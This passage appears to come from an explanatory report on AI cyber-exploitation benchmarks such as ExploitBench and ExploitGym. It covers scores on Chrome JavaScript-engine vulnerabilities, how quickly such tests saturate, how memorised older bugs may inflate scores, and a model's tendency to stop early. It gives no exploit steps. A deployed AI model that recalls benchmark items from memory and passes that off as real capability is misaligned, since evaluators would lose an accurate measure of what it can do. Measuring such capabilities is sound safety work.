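Even hard tests now go stale quickly. ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, appeared shortly after Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of them and that only one other model reached it, on two. Within six months, OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

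One remedy is to keep the method but use newer bugs. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memory of the older bugs may explain part of the drop, but the new ones may also have been harder. Experts knew or strongly suspected that each of the original 41 bugs could lead to a full attack. If the new set includes bugs that can't, even a perfect agent would score below 100 percent.

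Whether a fixed benchmark is saturated depends on which models someone wants to compare. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells automated security testing, therefore goes too far when he tells Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "useless" by late 2025. Irregular itself says that fixed benchmarks remain good for comparing smaller models, measuring particular skills and detecting when a new version has become worse. ExploitGym, for example, showed that Opus 4.7 tends to stop early. If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had instead searched different software for zero-days, the newer model's lower count could easily have been mistaken for bad luck or a shortage of bugs.
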